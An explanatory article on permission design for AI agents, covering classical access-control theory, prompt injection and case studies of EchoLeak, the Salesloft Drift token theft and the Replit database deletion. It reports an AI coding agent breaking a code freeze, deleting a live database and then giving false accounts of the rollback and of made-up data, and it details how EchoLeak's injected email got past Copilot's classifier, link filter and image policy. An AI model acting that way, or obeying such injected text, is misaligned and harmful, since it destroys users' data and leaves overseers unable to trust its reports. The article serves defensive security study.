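# Access controls and permission design for AI agents, and their part in adversarial security

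## Permissions, prompt injection and unauthorised action

Access control determines who may use a resource, such as a file, mailbox or network connection, and how. People and the fixed programs they ran used to hold permission to use such resources, and now AI agents hold it too. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act for a person or organisation, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing records. Its permissions are the tools, data, credentials and network routes that somebody has given it. Unless their enforcement is flawed, these permissions limit both what an outsider can do by steering the agent and what the agent can do if it oversteps its instructions without outside influence.

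Much of the theory of access control dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists were working out how multiple users could share a machine without having to trust every program on it. The theory only partly fits AI agents, which break some of its assumptions.

### How an agent comes to act

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop to complete a task that a user has set in ordinary language. Suppose an office assistant can read its user's mail, edit files and send messages, and the user asks it to find what colleagues have written about a product launch and save a summary. The model produces only text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a request to run a named tool with given arguments, in this case a mail search for the word "launch".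 The software around the model, called the harness, reads the request and runs the search. It sends a credential with the search, and the mail server checks this before returning any messages. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a permission. The harness adds the results to the model's input, the model writes another call, and the loop continues until the model writes no more calls.

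An action can be stopped outside the model if the harness blocks the call or the mail server rejects the credential. The server usually has little information besides the credential, so if the credential covers the whole mailbox, the server cannot distinguish a search the user wanted from one an attacker induced.

What a model is able to do, what it has been told to do, and what its permissions allow are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant's model can write a persuasive letter to every customer of the firm, but its instructions forbid it to contact customers. If the harness offers a sending tool and the credential covers the customer list, the model can still send the letter. If the harness offers no such tool, the model can't send it, however skilled it is and whatever its instructions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) builds its case on this point: an attacker can induce an agent with an external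 communication tool to leak documents, but cannot do so with an agent that lacks one, whatever text reaches the model. The argument holds only if the inventory includes every tool that can carry data out, such as one that loads web pages or writes to a folder outsiders can read.

Permissions also differ in how specific they are. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents), found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but by default do not authorise each call. In the office example, such a default would let the assistant send messages without checking the recipients or attachments. The finding covers only the audited frameworks, but the distinction matters for agent permissions generally, since most harm from a useful tool comes from the particular arguments passed to it.

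### The classical principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the field much of its vocabulary. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. Of its eight design principles, writers on agents most often invoke least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They added that it shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. To summarise mail about a launch, the office assistant needs permission to read messages and write one file, but not to send anything.

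Complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system must reliably identify the source of each request. If it stores the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result when someone's authority changes.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system allows only what somebody has expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this by how mistakes come to light. If someone forgets to put a legitimate recipient on a list of permitted ones, the message fails and the sender complains. A dangerous recipient left off a list of forbidden ones receives the message, and perhaps nobody notices.

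*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already described a mechanism that could enforce these principles, called the reference monitor. It was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a record of authorised access. The record can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, where each cell lists privileges such as reading or writing. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system invoke it for every access attempt, and that it be small enough for analysts to examine completely.

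Anderson required the monitor to be small enough to verify because, he observed, attempts to break into a system can reveal flaws, but their failure does not show that the system is secure. He applied his requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended that check when it worked on a user's behalf. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was also far too large for anyone to verify as a monitor itself.

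Anderson also explained that existing controls were weak because their designers had assumed violations would be accidental. As a result, the controls contained errors and failed against users who deliberately looked for gaps.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

A program can do harm using only permissions it was legitimately given. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable code, permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write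 to that directory.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. Making the compiler refuse to write to any file in SYSX would block users who have a legitimate right to write there. Refusing only the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and a longer list would need changing whenever someone added another. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or its user's, but other programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources with no way to keep them apart.

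The compiler is a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is led by someone without that authority to use it for them. Ambient authority makes this confusion easy. A program with ambient authority only names the thing it wants, and the system allows the access if any of the program's permissions covers it. The program never has to state which permission it is using, or on whose behalf.

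Hardy's remedy was the capability, which in security means a token that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the company would give it another for the statistics file, and the compiler would use the matching token to write each output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes the common belief that such systems are formally equivalent to access control lists, which record for each object who may use it. Its conclusion, quoted in a 2016 blog summary of the same name, links the confused deputy problem to ambient authority and adds that access control lists provide no way to pass a minimal set of rights to a new process.

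An office assistant whose credential covers an entire mailbox, in every call, has ambient authority in this sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the agent version of Hardy's story. An employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no right to read the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If R is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, a confused deputy arises when

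(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R,

and the agent carries out the access anyway. The framework's remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions and leave its own wider ones aside.

### Prompt injection

That remedy does not prevent prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, in which someone places text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The text can arrive in the user's own turn (direct injection) or in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool (indirect injection). Suppose one of the messages about the product launch comes from outside the firm and contains an instruction to forward the user's contracts to a given address. The user may read those contracts and send mail, so an assistant confined to the user's permissions can still comply. The message's author has no authority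 to do either, but the mail server has no record that the request came from that person.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect injection as a way to bypass authorisation, because the attacker initiates an action that the assistant carries out with the user's authority. The severity depends on how much authority the assistant has at that moment. If it can only read mail and write one file, an instruction injected into an email can at worst spoil a summary.

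*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in a family of attacks that arise when commands and data travel in one channel with no boundary between them. In SQL injection, a close relative, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the visitor types in database commands. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries rather than better detection of suspicious input. A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so the database can only treat that text as data. This works because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such division, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

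Training can make a model resist more injections, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist them all. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, under indirect injection in coding tasks. Attackers who adapted their attempts succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one try, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. A low one-try rate reduces the number of incidents in ordinary use, but an attacker who can send a hundred messages has a much higher chance of success.

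### Where agents strain the older ideas

An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's request would be much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation comes from outside the request, but it has to change the agent's behaviour because it explains how to use the tool. In another of their examples, a user asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and the agent finds that the issue depends on a second one and decides to summarise both. Few users would object to that. Whether such a change is welcome depends on how far the outside text widens the task and where that text came from, and current agents have no dependable record of its source.

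Tasks given in ordinary language also don't state the limits on what an agent may do. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can compare the list with the code. With an agent, the analyst has no such code to inspect before it starts. Christodorescu and colleagues derive a policy for an agent asked to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may not touch anything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by that time the agent has read text from strangers. Clearing the agent's memory before each new policy would be safe, but it would lose everything useful it had learned.

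Nobody writes such a policy by hand for each request, so several research systems try to generate one automatically. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes MiniScope, which reconstructs minimal permission scopes, Conseca, which generates a policy from the context of a task, and CapScope, which uses trusted input to set an upper limit for the whole task and checks each tool call against it. If a language model drafts the policy, however, part of the protection again depends on a component that nobody can verify in Anderson's sense. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) favours limiting agents through the access policies that an organisation or person already has. These policies don't have to be generated, but they were usually written for a whole job, so they permit far more than an agent needs for a single request such as summarising some mail.

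Complete mediation is also difficult because checks must sit where actions have a recognisable meaning. If the office assistant works by moving a mouse through a mail program, a rule about clicks cannot distinguish one contract or recipient from another. ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, therefore checks the messages that a browser sends to websites, where the same clicks appear as identifiable requests. Using the model itself as the monitor would avoid the problem of placement, but it would lose the certainty that Anderson wanted from a monitor. Even if the model refused 99 in 100 unauthorised requests, an attacker could look for the one it allowed.

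### Four causes of a harmful action

An unauthorised action is one that goes beyond what the agent's user or operator allowed, whether or not an attacker caused it. Suppose the office assistant sends the firm's contracts to an outside address when its user hadn't asked it to send anything. An outsider may have planted an instruction in a message. The model may have made a mistake, such as confusing two people with similar names. It may have been over-eager, and shared the contracts because a business partner seemed to need them for the launch. Or it may have pursued a goal that came from its training and that neither user nor operator set. These explanations imply very different things about the model, but a log of the action may not be enough to distinguish them, because the tool call is the same in each case.

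Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, offer a definition that brings this out. For a user's request q, let T_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, where an action is a tool call or a message to another agent, together with its arguments. An agent escalates its privileges if at any step it produces an action τ such that

τ ∉ T_q.

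The condition depends only on the action and the request, not on whether there was an attacker, what the motive was or what text the model had read. For the launch summary, T_q contains some searches, some reads and one file write. Sending the contracts is not in T_q, so a check that enforces T_q blocks the call whichever of the four explanations is true.

The evidence covers fewer causes of unauthorised action than the definition does. Ji and colleagues assume in their study that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them, and with their defence, SEAgent, the attack success rate was zero per cent on attack benchmarks. The case for using permission checks against mistakes, over-eagerness and the model's own goals rests on reasoning about how the check works. That reasoning is sound as long as the check runs outside the model and the model cannot alter it.

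Nobody knows T_q in advance, so any real rule only approximates it, and harmful actions pass where the rule is looser than the task. The cause of an action can also matter, even when the action is legitimate in itself. If the user has asked the assistant to send the contracts to the firm's lawyer, and a planted line has supplied a false address, a rule that permits one message with those attachments may allow it to go to that address. Designs such as CaMeL and Conflux address such cases by making permissions depend on who influenced an action.

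The cause of an unauthorised action also affects how strong a check must be. A simple rule may be enough to catch a model that confuses two names. An outsider looking for a gap, or a model pursuing a goal that the rule obstructs, may try many routes, so a check that covers the mail tool but not the file-sharing tool will stop only accidents. Anderson draws this contrast between containing errors and withstanding a malicious user.

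### Security controls and governance controls

A security control is a mechanism that enforces a limit or detects when it is breached. For example, a rule in the harness might reject any message from the assistant to an address outside the firm. A governance control is a rule or procedure that sets who may grant, review or revoke authority, and who is accountable for its use. For example, the firm might require a department head to approve external messaging before anyone enables it, and to review that approval every three months.

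The older literature already combined controls enforced by the system with controls that depend on people. Anderson's monitor enforces permissions set by an external authority, and his design assumes that other measures identify every user and physically protect the machines. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before an access, so that someone can judge whether the access is needed. An approval prompt, such as the one in the coding agent Claude Code, combines both kinds of control because the software holds back an action until a person decides whether to allow it.

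Saltzer and Schroeder note that to know whether a user can read a file, one must also ask whether that user can change the file's permissions, and then whether the user can change who may change them. If a department head restricts what an AI office assistant can do but lets it edit files, the assistant may be able to edit the file that lists its own permissions and remove the restrictions. An agent may also keep its access after a permission is withdrawn. If on Monday the department head withdraws the assistant's right to send mail, but its token stays valid until Friday and the mail server checks nothing else, the assistant can keep sending mail until the token expires.

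## EchoLeak and Drift: outsiders using an AI system's access

In 2025, outsiders found two ways to use access that companies had legitimately given to an AI product. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let outsiders use instructions in an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose data its user could read. In the Drift case, attackers stole the tokens that connected a website chatbot to companies' customer records and used them to read the records directly, without going through a model.

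### EchoLeak: an email that steers the assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, and only an organisation's employees can ask them. For each question, it searches the organisation's data and adds what it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Aim Labs' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), lists the places Copilot searches: the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, adds that Copilot could read whatever emails and files its user could read, but couldn't send email.

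The attack began with an email from outside the organisation. Aim Labs worded the email's instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let the message through. The email was long and covered many workplace topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it when the employee later asked about something else. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's answer presented that address as the location of an image, which the employee's browser would load automatically, sending the data without a click.

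The attack had to get past two more Microsoft controls. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also followed a content security policy, a list of domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server wasn't among the list's entries, which numbered about thirty, but one entry covered a Teams service that would fetch any outside address it received. The browser sent its request to that service, as the policy allowed, and the service then contacted the attacker's server.

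Every permission check in this chain applied its own rule correctly. The employee had logged in, the search returned files that the employee could read, and the image request went to an approved domain. The classifier and the link filter did fail, but they inspect text and don't control access. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, which makes Copilot a confused deputy. He calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

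An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input: the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. At any one moment, this was only part of what the employee could read.

No one is known to have lost data. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as unexploited and fully mitigated. Customers would have had trouble noticing an attack, because the email also told Copilot not to mention it, and Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, though both described an attack over the network that needed no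 privileges and no action by the user.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published the advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began to strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming external content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Those changes addressed this attack chain, but related problems have continued to appear. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records a command-injection flaw in Word Copilot that became public that October.

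### Drift: stolen tokens for a chatbot's connections

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, used it to let website visitors contact the company. The Record, a security news site, reports that the sales-software company Salesloft bought Drift in 2024, and that businesses using Drift typically connect it to Salesforce, where they store their customer records.

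The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to another without sharing a password. The authorised service receives an access token, which it sends with each request, and often a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Unless the receiving system applies further checks, a token works for anyone who presents it, including an AI agent that finds it.

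SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft held the tokens, so a customer's Salesforce data was only as safe as Salesloft's cloud environment. SpecterOps suspects that most customers did not realize this and regarded Drift as just another approved app.

Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and posted the findings on its *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices. Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from several repositories. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop, another news site, noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub or why the tokens were stored in the cloud environment.

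From 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the advisory from Google and Mandiant, list support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the records queried. They judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials, because the attacker then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. They also state that the theft did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform; Salesforce answered the requests because they came with valid tokens.

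Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. One of them, Cloudflare (2025), published an unusually precise account. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and spent several days listing record types, counting accounts and learning how many requests it would accept. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, which Cloudflare reconstructed from other logs. The cases contained customers' contact details and anything they had pasted into their messages, including 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let programs operate a customer's account. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious use of them.

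Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft kept the chatbot offline from 5 to 16 September, and in that time it replaced credentials, improved its logging, shortened sessions on internal systems and cut privileges to what each function needed. According to Mandiant's closing summary, personal access tokens, a kind of long-lived password for programs, no longer give access to Salesloft's GitHub account.

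### Why the same check fails differently

In EchoLeak, an authorised user made the request, but injected instructions made it serve someone else. In Drift, an attacker used a stolen but valid token. A model that resisted every injected instruction would therefore have stopped only EchoLeak, and a better way to recognise stolen tokens would have stopped only Drift.

The Drift attacker also had more control. An EchoLeak attacker had to wait for an employee to ask a question, could not be sure what Copilot would retrieve, and received only as much text as fits in a web address. With a token, the Drift attacker could explore a company's records for days and then copy them in bulk. But an EchoLeak attacker could start simply by sending an email, with no prior break-in, whereas the Drift attacker had first spent months inside a supplier's systems.

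### Data scope

A token's scope is the set of data and actions it permits. Salesloft's notices don't give the scope of the stolen tokens, but the attacker's activity shows some of what they permitted. At Cloudflare, the token let the attacker list every type of record, count users and export the text of all support cases. If Drift's chatbot only needed to open new cases and look up visitors' contact details, a token limited to those two actions would have prevented the export. But if Drift also needed old cases, for instance to show staff a visitor's history, even a token limited to what it needed would have exposed them.

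Two smaller parts of the incident show more directly how scope limits an attacker. The security company Sophos used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, so there was no Salesforce token to steal (Sophos, 2025). The attacker also stole tokens for Drift Email, which integrates with Google Workspace, and used them to read mail on 9 August. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker reached a very small number of accounts, because the tokens covered only accounts specifically configured to work with Drift. The attacker could not use them to access the rest of each customer's Workspace domain.

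A scope limits which records a token can open, but not what those records contain. The 104 API tokens in Cloudflare's support cases could have opened customers' own systems, which Drift had no access to. Cloudflare had never asked customers to put secrets in support messages. Keeping secrets out would require a separate control, such as software that detects and removes keys when a customer submits a case.

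For Copilot, scope covers both which files the assistant may search and which sources the model may receive together. Excluding a folder of merger documents would keep them out of any EchoLeak attack, but an employee's ordinary mail would remain exposed as long as Copilot was used to read it. Reddy and Gujral prefer to separate sources, arguing that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects.

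In their own comparison of defences, Reddy and Gujral are less confident, and list an internal-only default as failing against the final step, in which data leaves without a click. The two judgements are compatible if the default stops outside email from reaching the model but not an instruction that gets in another way, such as through a document an employee has copied from the web. They based the comparison on reasoning and ran no experiments, so it can't settle how well the separation would hold. The separation would certainly make the assistant less useful, since an assistant that ignores outside mail can't compare a customer's complaint with the internal record of the order.

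### Token lifetime and revocation

If a stolen token expires at time *e* and its issuer revokes it at time *r*, the thief can use it until

min(*e*, *r*),

whichever comes first. To prevent the theft at Cloudflare, one of the two had to fall before 11:11 on 17 August. Revocation came on 20 August, three days after the data had gone.

Shorter token lifetimes would have given only limited protection. A token that expired after an hour might have interrupted the attackers' days of exploration, but the export took less than four minutes, so attackers who already knew the layout of Salesforce records could have finished well within the hour. The Hacker News also reports that the attackers stole refresh tokens, which they could have used, along with any client credentials Salesforce required, to replace each access token as it expired.

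Larsen and colleagues recommend session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a compromised session lasts. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for all its connected services every week. The attacker had access to Cloudflare's records for about four and a half days before the export, so a weekly replacement might or might not have happened in time. Replacing secrets also does little if the attacker is still inside the supplier's systems and can collect the new token. Mandiant dates the suspicious activity it investigated from 22 March to 5 September.

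Revocation worked where it happened, but some credentials were revoked later than others. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens itself by changing the keys its application used. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys, and Salesloft had to ask them to revoke those keys in each service. Salesloft's early notices said the incident didn't affect customers without the Salesforce connection. On 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce tokens were invalidated, Google's investigators confirmed that the Drift Email tokens had been stolen, and Google then revoked them.

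Neither measure would have done much against EchoLeak. The attack used the employee's current session when the employee asked a question, so there was no stolen token to expire. Logging out would have ended that session, but the email would still have been in the mailbox at the next login. A company could have switched Copilot off if it had known of the problem. Microsoft knew in January, but the public did not find out until June, after the fix was in place.

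### Outbound destinations and source addresses

Willison (2025) attributes such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Copilot needs private data to be useful and can hardly avoid malicious text if it reads mail, so the ability to send data out is often the easiest of the three to remove.

Microsoft had already restricted which domains images could load from, but the attack succeeded because an approved domain would pass requests on. One permissive service on such a list can therefore undermine the whole restriction. Reddy and Gujral expect that a stricter policy, or a proxy that loads only images with a valid signature, would have stopped the automatic leak. Either measure would leave the injected instruction in the model's input, where it could still distort the answer the employee receives. A policy on images also doesn't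 cover links, and Aim Labs' earliest version of the attack relied on the employee clicking one.

The restriction also has to apply where the data leaves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email led the tool to visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The request came from the service's own servers, so a content security policy in the user's browser would not have stopped it, and neither the browser nor the employer's monitoring software would necessarily have seen it. The researchers who found the flaw reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

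In the Drift thefts from Salesforce, the useful restriction would have been on where requests came from. Limits on the chatbot's outbound traffic would not have helped here either, because the data went straight from Salesforce to the attacker. Salesloft said that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of IP addresses, and that customers should treat a Drift token used from anywhere else as suspect. The attacker used rented servers at AWS and DigitalOcean, as well as Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses, it would have refused those requests. An attacker with a foothold in Drift's own cloud environment might have managed to send requests from a permitted address, but that would have been harder, and perhaps easier for Salesloft to notice.

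### Decisions that have to come first

An administrator can set an expiry time or an address list in minutes, but only for a connection the organisation knows it has. The organisation therefore needs an inventory of connected applications that records what each can read, who approved it and who can switch it off. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to review every integration attached to it, which is slow if an organisation starts its inventory during an incident. The inventory must also cover its suppliers' accounts. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and then checked which of its vendors used it. Sophos also checked its suppliers, and on 3 September it was still waiting for one to answer.

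An inventory also reveals unused access. Sophos's Secureworks business shut down its Drift instance and all associated integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts from Salesforce. Shutting down a chatbot protects the data only if somebody also revokes its tokens, so the procedure for retiring an application has to include that step.

Narrowing a scope requires deciding what the access is for, which can't be done with a setting alone. Someone responsible for the support records has to weigh the convenience of letting a website chatbot see old cases against the exposure, ideally before approving the connection. Short token lifetimes depend less on each customer because the service that issues the tokens can make them the default, though someone still has to replace the keys that don't expire by themselves.

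Revoking access quickly requires someone with the authority to accept the disruption, and a company that hasn't decided in advance who that is risks spending the first hours of an incident deciding. Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity outside Drift. Customers could no longer import Salesforce records into Salesloft or log their sales activity back to Salesforce, and they lost access to current forecasts. Salesforce restored those connections on 7 September but, Salesforce Ben reported, kept Drift disabled.

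With EchoLeak, Microsoft made most of these decisions. It chose the approved domains and let outside mail and internal files reach the model together. Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Customers could decide whether to deploy Copilot, and could limit what a leak might contain by restricting which files each employee could open. Microsoft has since added ways to keep external messages out of Copilot, so customers must now decide which employees can do their work without Copilot using those messages.

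## Replit: an instruction that no permission enforced

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a company that runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to change nothing. There was no attacker, and the agent used access it held by design. The agent belonged to Replit, a platform where people describe an app in ordinary language and the agent writes the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Replit also hosts the finished app and its database.

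### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his post of 17 July, in which he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. A day later he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with made-up data and reports. By then he had declared a "code and action freeze", telling the agent to change nothing without his explicit permission. When he returned to the project, the contacts were gone. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the loss at 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

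When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. In many projects, a command of that name changes the database's tables to match the app's code, which can delete the data in them. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. The agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure and rated its severity 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked.

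The agent also told him, wrongly, that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as reversing database changes. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. Reports differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Either way, a user who believed the agent might have given up on data he could still recover.

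Lemkin went back to work on the app and tried to impose another freeze on 20 July. The agent broke it within seconds of his first exchange that day.

### What one user's account can establish

Lemkin's posts and screenshots are good evidence of what he asked for, what the agent replied, and that the records disappeared and came back. Masad independently confirmed the most important fact in a post of 20 July, which NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database while working in development. He called this unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

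The reason for the deletion is much less certain. Both over-eager action and a plain mistake fit what Lemkin saw. The agent's confession was a model's reply to an accusing question, and a model can write a plausible explanation of an earlier action whether or not the explanation is true. This agent had also just given a confident but false account of the rollback. If the database already appeared empty when the agent ran the command, either something else had emptied it or the agent had misread a failed query, and the agent's story doesn't establish which. The database server's logs could be used to establish the order of events, but a screenshot of the conversation can't.

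It is also unclear whether the eleven warnings Lemkin gave the agent were about the freeze. In its own account of the incident, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings just after describing a different fault, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so he may have been warning it to stop inventing data.

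One deletion is enough to prove that the permissions of Replit's agent allowed it, but a single case can't show how often the agent ignored instructions or whether it did so more than its competitors.

### One credential for testing and live use

At the time, according to SaaStr, Replit apps used the same database for development and for live customers. Lemkin writes that this possibility had never occurred to him. A Replit app opens its database with a connection string, a line of text that contains the database's address and password. The agent needed database access to build and test the app, and because there was only one database, that access also covered the live records, including the right to delete them. The credential was valid, so the database server carried out the agent's command.

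The freeze existed only as text in the agent's conversation, which the model received as input. The database server had no record of it, and the agent's credential permitted the same commands during the freeze as before it. Lemkin could repeat the instruction, but even an eleventh warning did not change what the credential permitted.

Enforcing the freeze would have required a control outside the model. Replit could, for example, have replaced the agent's database credential with a read-only one and made the harness reject file changes until Lemkin lifted the freeze. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible, and Lemkin thought the same of vibe-coding platforms in general.

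### Replit's changes

Masad announced several changes within days. Some enforce a limit, some make damage reversible, and others only advise the agent and its user.

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit introduced separate development and live databases for new apps. This separation enforces a limit on what the agent can change. Under the current design, each app's two databases have different connection strings. The agent's sessions receive the string for the development database, and only the published app receives the one for the live database. The agent can still look at live data for most apps, but only through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. If the agent today ran the command that deleted Lemkin's live database, it would affect the development database and leave the customers' records alone.

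Older apps did not get the separation immediately. Replit says that users whose apps are still on its previous database system can create a separate live database when they publish. Under that system, copying an app also copied its connection string, so two apps and their published versions could all write to one database. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss.

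The separation also covers only the databases that Replit manages. Users can store connection strings for outside databases in a project's secrets, and Replit's instructions for identifying an app's database include asking the agent to check those secrets. If a stored string opens a live database with another provider and the agent can use it, the old problem remains.

Changes to the structure of the live database, such as removing a column, now go through the publishing process. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of the live system, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. The software enforces the pause, but the protection depends on the user's judgement, which is a weakness on a platform for people who may not know what a column is. Replit warns that if the user doesn't confirm that a change is a rename, the publishing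 step drops the data in the old column.

Replit's recovery features make damage reversible. Project checkpoints can restore the code and, if the user selects the option, the development database, but Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explains that this doesn't automatically restore the live one. For live data, Replit's *Data recovery* describes a continuous history that lets users return the database to any second in the past seven days by default. If the agent deletes data at time *d* and someone starts the restoration at time *t*, a history of length *w* can bring the data back only if

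*t* − *d* < *w*.

The restoration also removes whatever customers legitimately added between *d* and *t*, unless somebody saves it and puts it back. Users can shorten the history to six hours or disable it. Replit's *What's new* (2026) also describes optional daily backups, but restoring from one can lose up to a day of work.

Giving the agent better access to Replit's documentation makes it more likely to answer correctly about rollback. A correct answer would have spared Lemkin some distress, but better access to documentation doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

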